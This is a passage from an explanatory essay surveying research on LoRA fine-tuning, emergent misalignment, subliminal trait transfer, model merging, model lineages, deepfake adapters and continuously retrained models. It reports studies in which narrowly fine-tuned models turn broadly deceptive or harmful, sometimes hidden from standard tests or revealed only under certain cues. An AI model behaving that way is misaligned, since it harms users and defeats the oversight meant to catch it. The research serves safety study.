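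The usual way to measure the effect is to ask eight open questions many times and have another language model score each reply from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30 for alignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that about 20% of replies from the tuned GPT-4o were misaligned, and about 50% of those from the newer GPT-4.1. Betley's group found no such effect in a control model trained on secure code. The 20% is probably higher than the general rate. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's group chose the eight questions after seeing the results, and that 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%.

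The implications of training examples seem to matter more than their content. When Betley's group presented the same flawed code as teaching material, most of the misalignment disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one later test in which open-weight models trained on the teaching version were still significantly more misaligned than the base model.

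A group led by Edward Turner extended the result in 2025. They replaced the code with harmful advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, and showed that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often three adapters trained on such advice gave misaligned replies to nine test prompts. The rates were 38.9% for the medical adapter, 50.7% for the finance adapter and 41.7% for the sports adapter.

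The experimenters then traced much of this very broad change in behaviour to a few components. In each adapted model, they replaced the computations of five chosen attention heads (small units of the attention mechanism that work in parallel) with the base model's, and the rates fell to 22.9%, 12.5% and 11.1%. Replacing random heads from the same layers barely lowered the rates.

### Lower ranks can spread further

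One would expect an adapter with fewer weights to do less damage. Drake and Eberstadt found the opposite in one case. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley's 6,000 insecure answers, in a single pass, with LoRA adapters of different ranks:

| Rank | Misaligned replies to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

The rank-32 adapter averaged 3.4% over several training runs, while full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.3%. With LoRA, training on insecure code gave a clearly higher rate than the secure-code control, but with full fine-tuning it did not.

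Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a pretrained model already contains something like a malicious character, because its training text is full of malicious characters. Inside the model, this character corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of change in the numbers that pass from layer to layer. A high-rank adapter has room to store a specific habit of writing insecure code. A rank-1 adapter has very little room, but it can make insecure code more likely by strengthening the existing character. To test whether the direction causes misbehaviour, Drake and Eberstadt extracted it from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned replies 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions.

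This pattern has limits. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, the share of misaligned replies stayed at or below about 2% at every adapter rank. Full fine-tuning also caused misalignment when the training data was openly harmful. After full fine-tuning on 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice, 22% of the 32-billion-weight model's replies were misaligned, compared with 1% after good medical advice. Biderman's finding that adapters forget less than full fine-tuning therefore doesn't carry over simply to safety. A small adapter may preserve a model's general knowledge while strengthening a trait that full fine-tuning would have left unchanged.

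### Whether the effect persists in newer models

Emergent misalignment is less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They trained a rank-32 adapter for each model with one pass through 5,400 code examples, repeated the training with a second random seed, and used secure code as the control. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do to someone who betrayed them, and a language model graded the completions from 0 to 10. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B became clearly more misaligned with both seeds. DeepSeek's average grade fell 3.1 and 4.4 points further after insecure code than after secure code, and Qwen's fell 1.0 and 1.2 points further. Three more models showed the effect with only one seed.

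They also saved copies of each model during training and found that the misbehaviour appeared late. On average, a model had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill before its other behaviour changed. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping training early avoided the misbehaviour and kept at least 90% of the skill.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, are less encouraging about this remedy. They tried various learning schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. The two results are compatible if learning the last few per cent of the task causes the loss of alignment. In that case, a business that can accept 93% of the skill could stop training early, but it would need to safety-test each saved copy to know when.

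Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, in late 2026. They trained a rank-32 adapter for each combination of 8 open-weight models and 13 datasets known to cause the effect. In place of eight questions they used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and left out any item on the same subject as the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ after, the shift is

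$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the fraction of the remaining room for misbehaviour that training used up. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5. The table shows the average shift over all the datasets.

| Base model | All eight kinds | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
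| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Twelve of the datasets had controls with the same prompts but well-behaved answers, and these produced shifts close to zero. This is the best evidence that the misbehaviour comes from the content of the answers rather than from the rank-32 adapter itself.

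The two newest models, at the bottom of the table, changed least, but it is too early to conclude that developers have solved the problem. Gemma 4 still shifted by 0.425 on deception. The models' deception rates before training ranged from 46% to 70%, and if Gemma 4 started at 60%, this shift would take it to 77%. In Qwen3.8, a hybrid model, only 16 of the 64 layers have ordinary attention matrices, and the LoRA adapters did not change the corresponding parts of the other 48. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA may have less effect on such a model, but the adapters did learn their training data, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

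There are also reasons to discount the highest results in the table. Ministral lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad replies may come from reduced ability. Each combination had only one training run. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. However, the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion weights, far fewer than either of the two models that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently affected.

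The effect also depends on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow fine-tuning did produce misalignment, and a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once. This quick cure depended largely on differences in reply length. When the experimenters evened out the lengths, models went back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the training data changed. The experimenters are therefore cautious about whether the phenomenon reflects a stable change inside the model. Either way, it is a problem for customers, who are unlikely to think of checking for a change in reply length.

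Independent researchers cannot determine this for OpenAI's newest models, because the company's self-serve fine-tuning covered only older ones. They have had to use those older models and open-weight models instead.

### What a single score can hide

Most of these studies reduce a model's conduct to one percentage. To check what that misses, Domingues and colleagues also gave their 104 adapted models the original eight questions. The percentage was a good guide to how much a model had changed overall but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Averaged over the models, adapters trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions although discrimination had shifted by 0.18, and adapters trained on wrong mathematics scored 0.00 although deception had shifted by 0.31. Among pairs of adapted models with identical percentages, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of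 misbehaviour.

Some remedies also hide the problem from tests. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a 2026 study found that three common remedies reduced misalignment but made some of it appear only when a prompt contained certain cues, some of them entirely innocent. Drake and Eberstadt tried to reduce misalignment by pushing the model away from the malicious direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but the rate of misaligned replies rose from about 24% to about 50%. The same kind of intervention works when the training data is insecure code, so its success depends on the data.

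### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone who checks training data carefully can find the flawed code or harmful advice used in the emergent misalignment experiments. But Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that has no visible connection with them, an effect called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. An experimenter instructs one model, the teacher, to love cats and asks it to continue sequences of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers. The experimenter then trains a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, leaving out the instruction about cats. The student answers "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud's group found the effect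 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, using rank-8 adapters, with a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein note that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

In Cloud's experiments the trait passed only if teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified version of the group's mathematical argument. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let $d$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ be a table of how strongly each weight affects the answers to number prompts. The teacher's answers then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. One training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

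$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J d, \quad \text{so that} \quad d \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The student's change never points away from the teacher's, although the training data concerned only numbers.

Suppose a toy model has two weights. The first sets its preference for owls, and its number answer is the sum of both. The teacher's change is $d = (1, 0)$, which raises its number answer by 1. With $\eta = 0.5$, training a student with the same base on the teacher's number answer changes the student's weights by $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its number answer now matches the teacher's, and its preference for owls has risen half as much as the teacher's did. If a student has a different base, where the number answer is the second weight minus the first, training it to raise its answer by 1 changes its weights by $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which reduces its preference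 for owls.

Later experiments support the idea that a single direction carries the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), removing one direction from the student's internal numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect, across several LoRA ranks. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, can store only one direction for each matrix, but that is enough for a trait of this kind.

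### Conditions for transfer

Nief and colleagues think the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students at many ranks and found that transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, strongest in between, and absent with full fine-tuning. The base model expressed a preference for wolves 8.9% of the time, compared with 50.4% for students at rank 32 and 1.0% at rank 2. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. When students trained with Qwen's default system prompt were run without one, the wolf rate at rank 32 was 12.9%. They found no transfer with Llama 3.1.

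*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) contradicts part of this. With Pythia-160M, a very small research model, preferences also passed from teacher to student under full fine-tuning. A shared starting point was not strictly necessary either. The paper compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students beat every control, and the typical gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When they came from two Pythia models that had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% beat every control, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. When they came from two different model families, 14% did, with a typical gain of 2.5 points.

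So the original claim needs softening, from "only between related models" to "much more strongly between related models", at least for small models and simple preferences passed on through numbers. Some developers, however, train a student on the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token instead of on finished text. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teachers and students from the same model.

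Traits can also last through several rounds of copying. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, used 90 examples and a rank-16 adapter to give Qwen2.5-7B a liking for owls. They then trained a student, a new adapter on a fresh copy of the base model, using number sequences the first model had written. They trained the next student on that student's numbers, and so on for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its replies and the tenth in 21.1%, while the base model mentioned them in none of 300. After the first step, the trait lost about a tenth of its strength per generation. These figures come from three chains, and the researchers picked two of the starting models because more of their output passed the number filter, so an average chain might do worse. One model wrote mostly words when asked for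 numbers, which left too little data to train its students, and its chain ended.

When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal numbers still showed the trait on every prompt. A tester who used the wrong instructions would have concluded that the models didn't have the trait.

A test can also miss the change by looking for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model sometimes shifts more towards a different trait than towards its teacher's. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait, even when the teacher hated the animal or colour.

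### Why a shared base matters here

When a provider runs a thousand adapters on one frozen base, every pair of variants shares that base, and traits pass most easily between models with a shared base. If the customers had started from a dozen unrelated bases, traits would pass poorly between most pairs. The adapter ranks that businesses commonly use, from 8 to 128, include those at which Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer.

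The transfer still requires one variant's output to enter another's training data, which can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the furniture shop's adapter writes excellent replies, and the provider uses it to produce 10,000 sample emails to train an adapter for a new lighting shop that has no records of its own. If the furniture adapter had picked up a habit of discouraging refund claims, staff could delete every sample that mentions refunds and might still pass some of the habit on. This is inheritance in Lewontin's sense, although neither adapter file derives from the other and the base hasn't changed. Contracts that keep one customer's data out of another's training prevent this, as long as they cover what the models write as well as what the customers supply.

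How far bad training data can shift a fine-tuned model also depends on its base model, so customers who share a base share its vulnerability or resistance. In Domingues's comparison, the same 13 datasets shifted Ministral by more than half of the possible range and Qwen3.8 hardly at all.

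## Merging fine-tunes, and the families of models that descend from one base

Traits can pass between variants indirectly, through training data. A shared base also lets them pass directly, because anyone who holds two fine-tuned models can combine their weights into a third by arithmetic, with no further training. Hobbyists took this up early with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) reports that for some time the most popular versions of Stable Diffusion were merges made by enthusiasts, rather than the originals or fine-tunes. Merged models also came to dominate a well-known public ranking of open language models.

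### Adding and averaging weights

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the complete lists of weights of two models, and choose a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2.$$

Suppose the furniture shop and the lighting shop have each fine-tuned the same base, and two of its billions of weights are $(1.0,\ 2.0)$. Training moved them to $(1.4,\ 2.6)$ in the furniture model and $(1.4,\ 1.4)$ in the lighting model. An equal average gives $(1.4,\ 2.0)$. The merge keeps the full change to the first weight because both shops had raised it by 0.4. It returns the second weight to its base value because the shops had moved it by 0.6 in opposite directions, and this erases whatever each shop had taught the model through that weight.

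Task arithmetic gives more control. It works with the difference between each fine-tune and the base, which in this setting people call a task vector:

$$\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_k \lambda_k \tau_k.$$

The furniture task vector is $(0.4,\ 0.6)$ and the lighting task vector is $(0.4,\ -0.6)$. Factors of 0.5 each give the plain average again. Factors of 1 each give $(1.8,\ 2.0)$, where the first weight is further from the base than in either parent. Factors of 1 for furniture and 0.5 for lighting give $(1.6,\ 2.3)$, which is closer to the furniture model on the second weight, where the two conflict.

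Two refinements deal with conflicts weight by weight. TIES first discards each model's smallest changes. For each remaining weight, it adds up the changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. If one model raised a weight by 0.6 and another lowered it by 0.2, the total is positive, so TIES uses $+0.6$, where a plain average would use $+0.2$. DARE deletes a random share of each model's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes half, a change of 0.4 becomes either 0 or 0.8. *EvoPref* (2026) reports that the DARE experiments found 90 to 99% of the changes in fine-tuned language models to be redundant.

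All these methods match weights by position, so the models must have the same shape and, in practice, descend from the same base. A provider that builds a thousand variants on one frozen base therefore makes them easy to merge with each other.

LoRA adapters can be merged without touching the base at all. Adding two adapters is the same as joining their small matrices side by side:

$$B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} B_1 & B_2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} A_1 \\ A_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

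Joining two adapters of rank $r$ gives matrices with an inner dimension of $2r$, and the sum of $K$ such adapters has rank at most $K \times r$. Two rank-16 adapters therefore merge into one of rank at most 32. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, 256 rank-16 adapters could add up to rank 4096, which is enough to express any change to the matrix. TIES can raise the rank faster because it edits individual entries. For example, a 2 by 2 matrix of ones has rank 1, and setting its bottom-right entry to zero raises the rank to 2. So the rank limit on each adapter doesn't apply to a merge of many adapters.

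A provider could keep the merged adapter separate and leave the base file unchanged. But anyone who publishes the merge as a single model publishes a new full set of weights, even if none of its parents changed the base. The merge is also a variant that nobody has tested. And because the merging factors can take any value, two approved adapters can produce an unlimited number of merges.

### Searching for a good recipe

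Choosing the factors by hand is guesswork, so Akiba's group at the Tokyo company Sakana AI used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many candidates and generates new ones close to the best so far. The group wanted a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese. The three parents were a Japanese model and two English mathematics models (WizardMath and Abel), all fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, an open-weight base with 7 billion weights.

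Each parent had two settings, its factor and the share of its changes that the merge would keep. The algorithm began with every setting at 0.5. In each round it drew a batch of combinations of settings, merged the parents accordingly, and tested each merged model on 1,069 problems that the group had translated into Japanese. A combination's score was the share of problems its model answered correctly. The next batch clustered around the combinations that had scored well. After 1,000 trials the group kept the best merge and tested it on 250 other problems, counting an answer as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

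| Model | Mathematics in Japanese | General Japanese (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| Merge with TIES, common settings | 4.4% | 63.7 |
| Merge with DARE and TIES, common settings | 35.2% | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tune of a parent on the same 1,069 problems | 43.2% | 55.9 |
| Evolved merge | 52.0% | 70.5 |

The evolved merge beat all three parents. It also beat the best fine-tune, though by only 22 answers out of 250. The search mattered, because the same methods did much worse with common settings. The factors it found added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the parents' changes rather than averaging them. It combined two abilities that separate parents already had, and the scoring rule helps explain the size of the gain, since a mathematics model that solved a problem but reasoned in English got no credit.

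Akiba and colleagues also tried a method that left the weights unchanged and searched for a new order in which to run the parents' layers. A word might pass through layer 10 of one model and then layer 12 of another. This reached only 36.4% with two of the original parents, but combining the evolved merge with the Japanese parent produced a model of about 10 billion weights that reached 55.2%. Someone could use this method to build a new model in which every layer still matched a published one.

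The process is breeding in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because people chose the parents and the measure of success. But no person looked at the 999 rejected merges, and the only measure was the number of correct answers. If an unsafe merge had solved more problems, the search would have selected it. The method is limited mainly by the computation it needs, since 1,000 trials of 1,069 problems require more than a million answers. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, describes these repeated evaluations as a substantial computational burden and proposes a way to cut them drastically. *EvoPref* applies crossover, the recombination of two parents, directly to LoRA adapters, which brings the idea closer to a provider's business.

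### Which behaviour a merge inherits

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several popular merging methods and found that they passed on a parent's misalignment as well as its expertise. They then added generated examples of safe behaviour to the data that some methods use to tune the merge, so that it was optimised for safety as well as skill. The resulting models were both competent and safe.

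Task arithmetic is another remedy. Subtracting a model's weights from those of its safety-trained version gives a vector that represents the safety training, and anyone can add this vector to a different fine-tune of the same base. Thakkar et al. (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*, did this with Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance, and report large gains in safety with little or no loss of specialist ability. However, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that subtracting the same vector from a safety-tuned model can recover an unaligned one.

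Merging can also weaken safety training by accident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) studied merging instruction-tuned models with the raw models they came from, which people do to make the models' confidence better calibrated. For Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, scores on a test of toxic language worsened as the share of raw weights grew, until they settled at about the raw model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk to the world, since the raw model is already public. That is reasonable for the public, but a furniture shop would compare the merge with the instruction-tuned model it would otherwise have used, and the merge scores worse on toxic language.

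Zhou and Rodolà (2026) ran the most informative experiments, in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They used publicly available adapters that earlier researchers had trained on bad medical or financial advice. Each adapter gives bad advice on its own subject, as trained, but also shows emergent misalignment, misbehaving broadly on other subjects without being trained to. Zhou and Rodolà merged the adapters in varying proportions and had a language model grade the replies.

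Merging the medical adapter with the financial one left the broad misbehaviour almost intact, but the misbehaviour faded quickly when the medical adapter was merged with a harmless one of matched size. The table gives the results on Qwen2.5-14B. The middle column compares the merge with the weighted average of its two parents, and the last column compares it with the medical adapter alone.

| Partner's share of the merge | Broad misbehaviour left, misaligned partner | Broad misbehaviour left, harmless partner |
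|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% |

The pattern was the same on Llama-3.1-8B. So Hammoud's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", is too strong as a general rule. The effect of merging in a bad model depends a lot on whether the other parents share its fault.

The narrow fault survived merging better than the broad one. With 40% of the harmless partner in the mix, the Qwen merge kept only 10% of its broad misbehaviour but 37% of its bad medical advice. Across four adapters and seven proportions, the narrow fault outlasted the broad one by a statistically significant margin in 22 of 28 cases, and the reverse never happened. So if a provider merges an adapter of doubtful origin with several good ones, the result may give clean answers to the usual open-ended questions about its wishes and ruling the world. It may still give dangerous advice on the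 one subject the adapter's maker trained it on, and the provider may not know which subject that was.

To find the reason, Zhou and Rodolà deleted a random part of each adapter's changes without merging in a partner. With 60% of the changes left, the narrow fault kept roughly 20 to 30% of its strength, and the broad one never kept more than about 10%. The adapter apparently stores the trained behaviour more redundantly, so it survives more damage. The merging method also matters. With a 10% share of the harmless partner, a plain weighted sum kept 85% of the broad misbehaviour in the Qwen model, while TIES kept 48%. TIES also removed more of the trained behaviour, although it is designed to preserve it.

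Zhou and Rodolà scaled the harmless adapters to match the faulty ones, and the results can change without this step. One unscaled adapter, trained for document retrieval, removed both faults when it made up only a tenth of the mix, while an unscaled mathematics adapter left the gap between the faults unchanged. The experiments merged only adapters, not complete models. The language model's grading seems sound, since one human reader agreed with it on 90% of 62 sampled replies.

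Merging can't produce some abilities. Zhou and Rodolà also studied adapters that let a model read another model's internal numbers and answer questions about them. One parent adapter had learned to classify those numbers, and the other to answer questions about hidden instructions. The adapters were then tested on finding a secret word that a model had been trained to conceal, a task neither parent had practised. Neither parent got more than 9.5% right, and every merge of the two got between 6.2% and 12.6%. An adapter trained on both parents' tasks together got 23.7%.

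A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the parents' changes to three weights are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and joint training produces $(1, 1, 2)$. Any weighted sum of the parents' changes has a zero in the third place, so the best available merge, $(1, 1, 0)$, accounts for only a third of the squared length of the joint change. The measured shares were 37% on one base model and 30% on another. Akiba's merge probably succeeded because its parents already had the two abilities it needed. Merging therefore creates variety mostly by recombining what earlier training produced, which limits how much novelty it adds.

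A merged model needs full testing, even if its parents passed their tests and the merge passed a quick check. *AlignMerge* (2025) found that ordinary merging sometimes produced replies that stayed under a toxicity filter's threshold but had drifted from the safest parent's behaviour, which a pass-or-fail test would miss. Owners may be able to prevent others from merging their adapters. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) trains an adapter to perform badly when its contribution shrinks, as it does when merging averages it with another adapter. In tests on a Llama model, merging lowered the adapter's accuracy on school mathematics, as intended. This method can help owners protect good work, but the maker of a harmful adapter has no reason to use it.

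### Family trees on Hugging Face

When thousands of people fine-tune and merge each other's models, the models form families with ancestors and descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the largest public collection of these families, using the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where an uploader can state which model a new one derives from. The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 147 members over five generations. Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, of which 5 were fine-tunes and 13 were copies with rounded weights. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. Some lineages on the site were nearly 40 generations deep.

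Laufer and colleagues tested whether models in the same family resemble each other by comparing their metadata, which lists such things as the licence, task, languages and software library. They turned each model's metadata into a list of terms and scored each pair of models from 0 to 1 by how much their lists overlapped, giving rare terms more weight. Models in the same family had much more similar metadata than random pairs, and similarity generally declined with distance in the family tree.

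Unexpectedly, two fine-tunes of the same parent were more alike, on average, than either was to the parent. If changes were rare and random, a fine-tune would be closer to its parent, because it differs from its parent by one set of changes and from its sibling by two. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are frequent and that siblings tend to change in the same direction. For example, a base might list eight languages and a restrictive licence. If two teams independently fine-tune it for English customer service and label the results "English" and "Apache 2.0", the two new records match each other but not the base.

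This fits Boudry and Friederich's point that developers make changes on purpose. But large families count for much more in the averages, because a parent with 500 children supplies 124,750 sibling pairs while a parent with two supplies one. Some of the likeness may also come from the training software, which fills in parts of the record automatically, so two fine-tunes made with the same program could look related for that reason alone.

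Individual traits drifted in consistent directions:

- **Licences.** In 15% of 320,065 recorded parent–child pairs, the child had a different licence. The usual movement was from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, obliges anyone who passes on a modified model to pass on its conditions, including restrictions on use. Its most common replacements were two licences without such conditions, Apache 2.0 and MIT.
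- **Languages.** Bases tended to list many languages and their descendants few, very often only English.
- **Documentation.** A parent's model card (the page that describes its purpose, performance and risks) was about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

The licence result matters most for control. A base developer may rely on conditions of use to restrain everyone downstream, but in many lineages those conditions disappear as the weights are passed on. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Thinner documentation also weakens control, because anyone approving a fine-tune of a fine-tune has less information with each generation.

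None of this measures behaviour. A fine-tune that lists only English may still answer in all of its parent's languages, and two models with identical records may differ completely in what they refuse to do. The similarity analysis covers only fine-tunes. Laufer and colleagues left out adapters and rounded copies because these rarely have descendants, and merges because a model with two parents doesn't fit into a tree. So their best-known finding, about siblings, doesn't cover the kind of variant the furniture shop uses. The data also miss every relationship an uploader didn't record and all models companies keep private.

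Merges were much rarer than fine-tunes in the data. If merges become common, Laufer and colleagues expect them to connect separate families until nearly all the models on the site belong to one network. A harmful trait could then spread between branches previously related only through their base model, although Zhou and Rodolà's results suggest that a broad fault would fade as it spread unless the other models in the merges shared it.

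### Deepfake adapters on unchanged image models

FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had the most recorded children of any model on Hugging Face. Image generators are also the clearest case of unapproved variants multiplying on a fixed base. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied variants made to produce realistic pictures of a particular real person. Its main source was Civitai, a site for sharing image models, where uploaders can attach the tag "Celebrity".

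By the end of 2024, Civitai offered 34,439 models with this tag, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. The uploaders had labelled 80% of the models as LoRA adapters. Guides on the web described training such an adapter from as few as 20 photographs, in about 15 minutes, on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Not all of the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

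The researchers then went through 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on the two sites by hand and found about 2,080 that targeted identifiable people. Of these, 96% depicted women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent, and many of the tags and descriptions hinted at sexual use.

Uploads grew from the first tagged model in November 2022 to almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. They jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and by December 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. Replacing an old base with a better one thus gave makers better material, and they produced more variants.

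The Stable Diffusion and Flux files never changed during any of this, and each adapter may well have stayed as its maker uploaded it. But the third condition, a closed set of variants, was not met, because the developers had released the weights and nobody could refuse a new adapter before people used it.

The sites that host the files have some power to refuse them. Hugging Face forbids content published without the consent of the people it represents, and 3.8% of the variants the researchers examined there depicted real people. The share was 18.5% on Civitai, whose rules dealt mainly with the pictures shown on the site and did not clearly ban the models themselves. The rules may explain only part of the gap, because the two sites attract different users and the researchers filtered each site's models differently. Civitai did act against models meant for producing child abuse material, and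 reported blocking 400 attempts to upload them.

Uploading was also concentrated. About 2,800 people had posted all the "Celebrity" models on Civitai, and one had posted 975, so banning a few accounts could slow the supply noticeably. The count could be too high or too low because it depends on how uploaders tagged their work, and it leaves out models that people kept at home or traded privately. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they didn't measure how convincing the results are. Removing an adapter from a site also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, which run on their own computers with a base model that works as well as it did when it was released.

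## Adapters that are updated again and again

The deepfake adapters on Civitai multiplied, but each one may well have stayed as its maker uploaded it. Other adapters keep changing after people start to use them, such as the one the furniture shop retrains every night. That adapter has the same rank and takes up the same space in April as in March, yet the shop has gone from customising a model to running one that keeps learning. Unlike the adapter's size, the interval between updates distinguishes the two, because it determines whether anyone has time to test one version before the next replaces it.

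### One training run, or a chain of them

Most customisation happens once. AWS's *New serverless model customization capability in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025) describes the usual steps on Amazon's cloud service, in which a developer defines the task, prepares data, chooses a model and a training method, trains, and evaluates the result for deployment. The customer owns the trained weights and can wait to deploy them until testing is finished.

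AWS's *Continuous customization* describes how to continue training an adapter. A new job loads the LoRA weights from the previous job, resets the training software's records of past steps, and trains on new data or with a new method. The furniture shop could train first on sample replies, then on pairs of better and worse replies, and repeat the second stage whenever it collected new feedback. The customer starts each job, so it decides how often to update the adapter and can test each new version before using it. If the shop ran one job a month, its variant would stay frozen between jobs.

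AWS gives no figures for how an adapter performs after many such jobs. Shuttleworth's experiment gives reason for caution, because a small model trained on six tasks in a row lost its earlier abilities. The parallel is inexact because the experiment merged each adapter into the weights before starting another, while SageMaker keeps training a single adapter.

### Several new versions a day

Cursor works on a scale of hours. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, and users show what they think of each suggestion by accepting or ignoring it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the scoring with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

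$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so training pushes the model to make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%.

The training method needs feedback on the current version's own suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which would allow 12 to 16 versions a day. GitHub, which sells a similar feature, shipped several major updates to it in the months after launch.

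By Cursor's own figures, the resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the improvement came almost entirely from leaving out unwanted ones. Jain does not say whether the updates go into an adapter or into all the weights, and describes no approval step between versions.

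In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights, so this is full fine-tuning. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In live comparisons, the measure of how often Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

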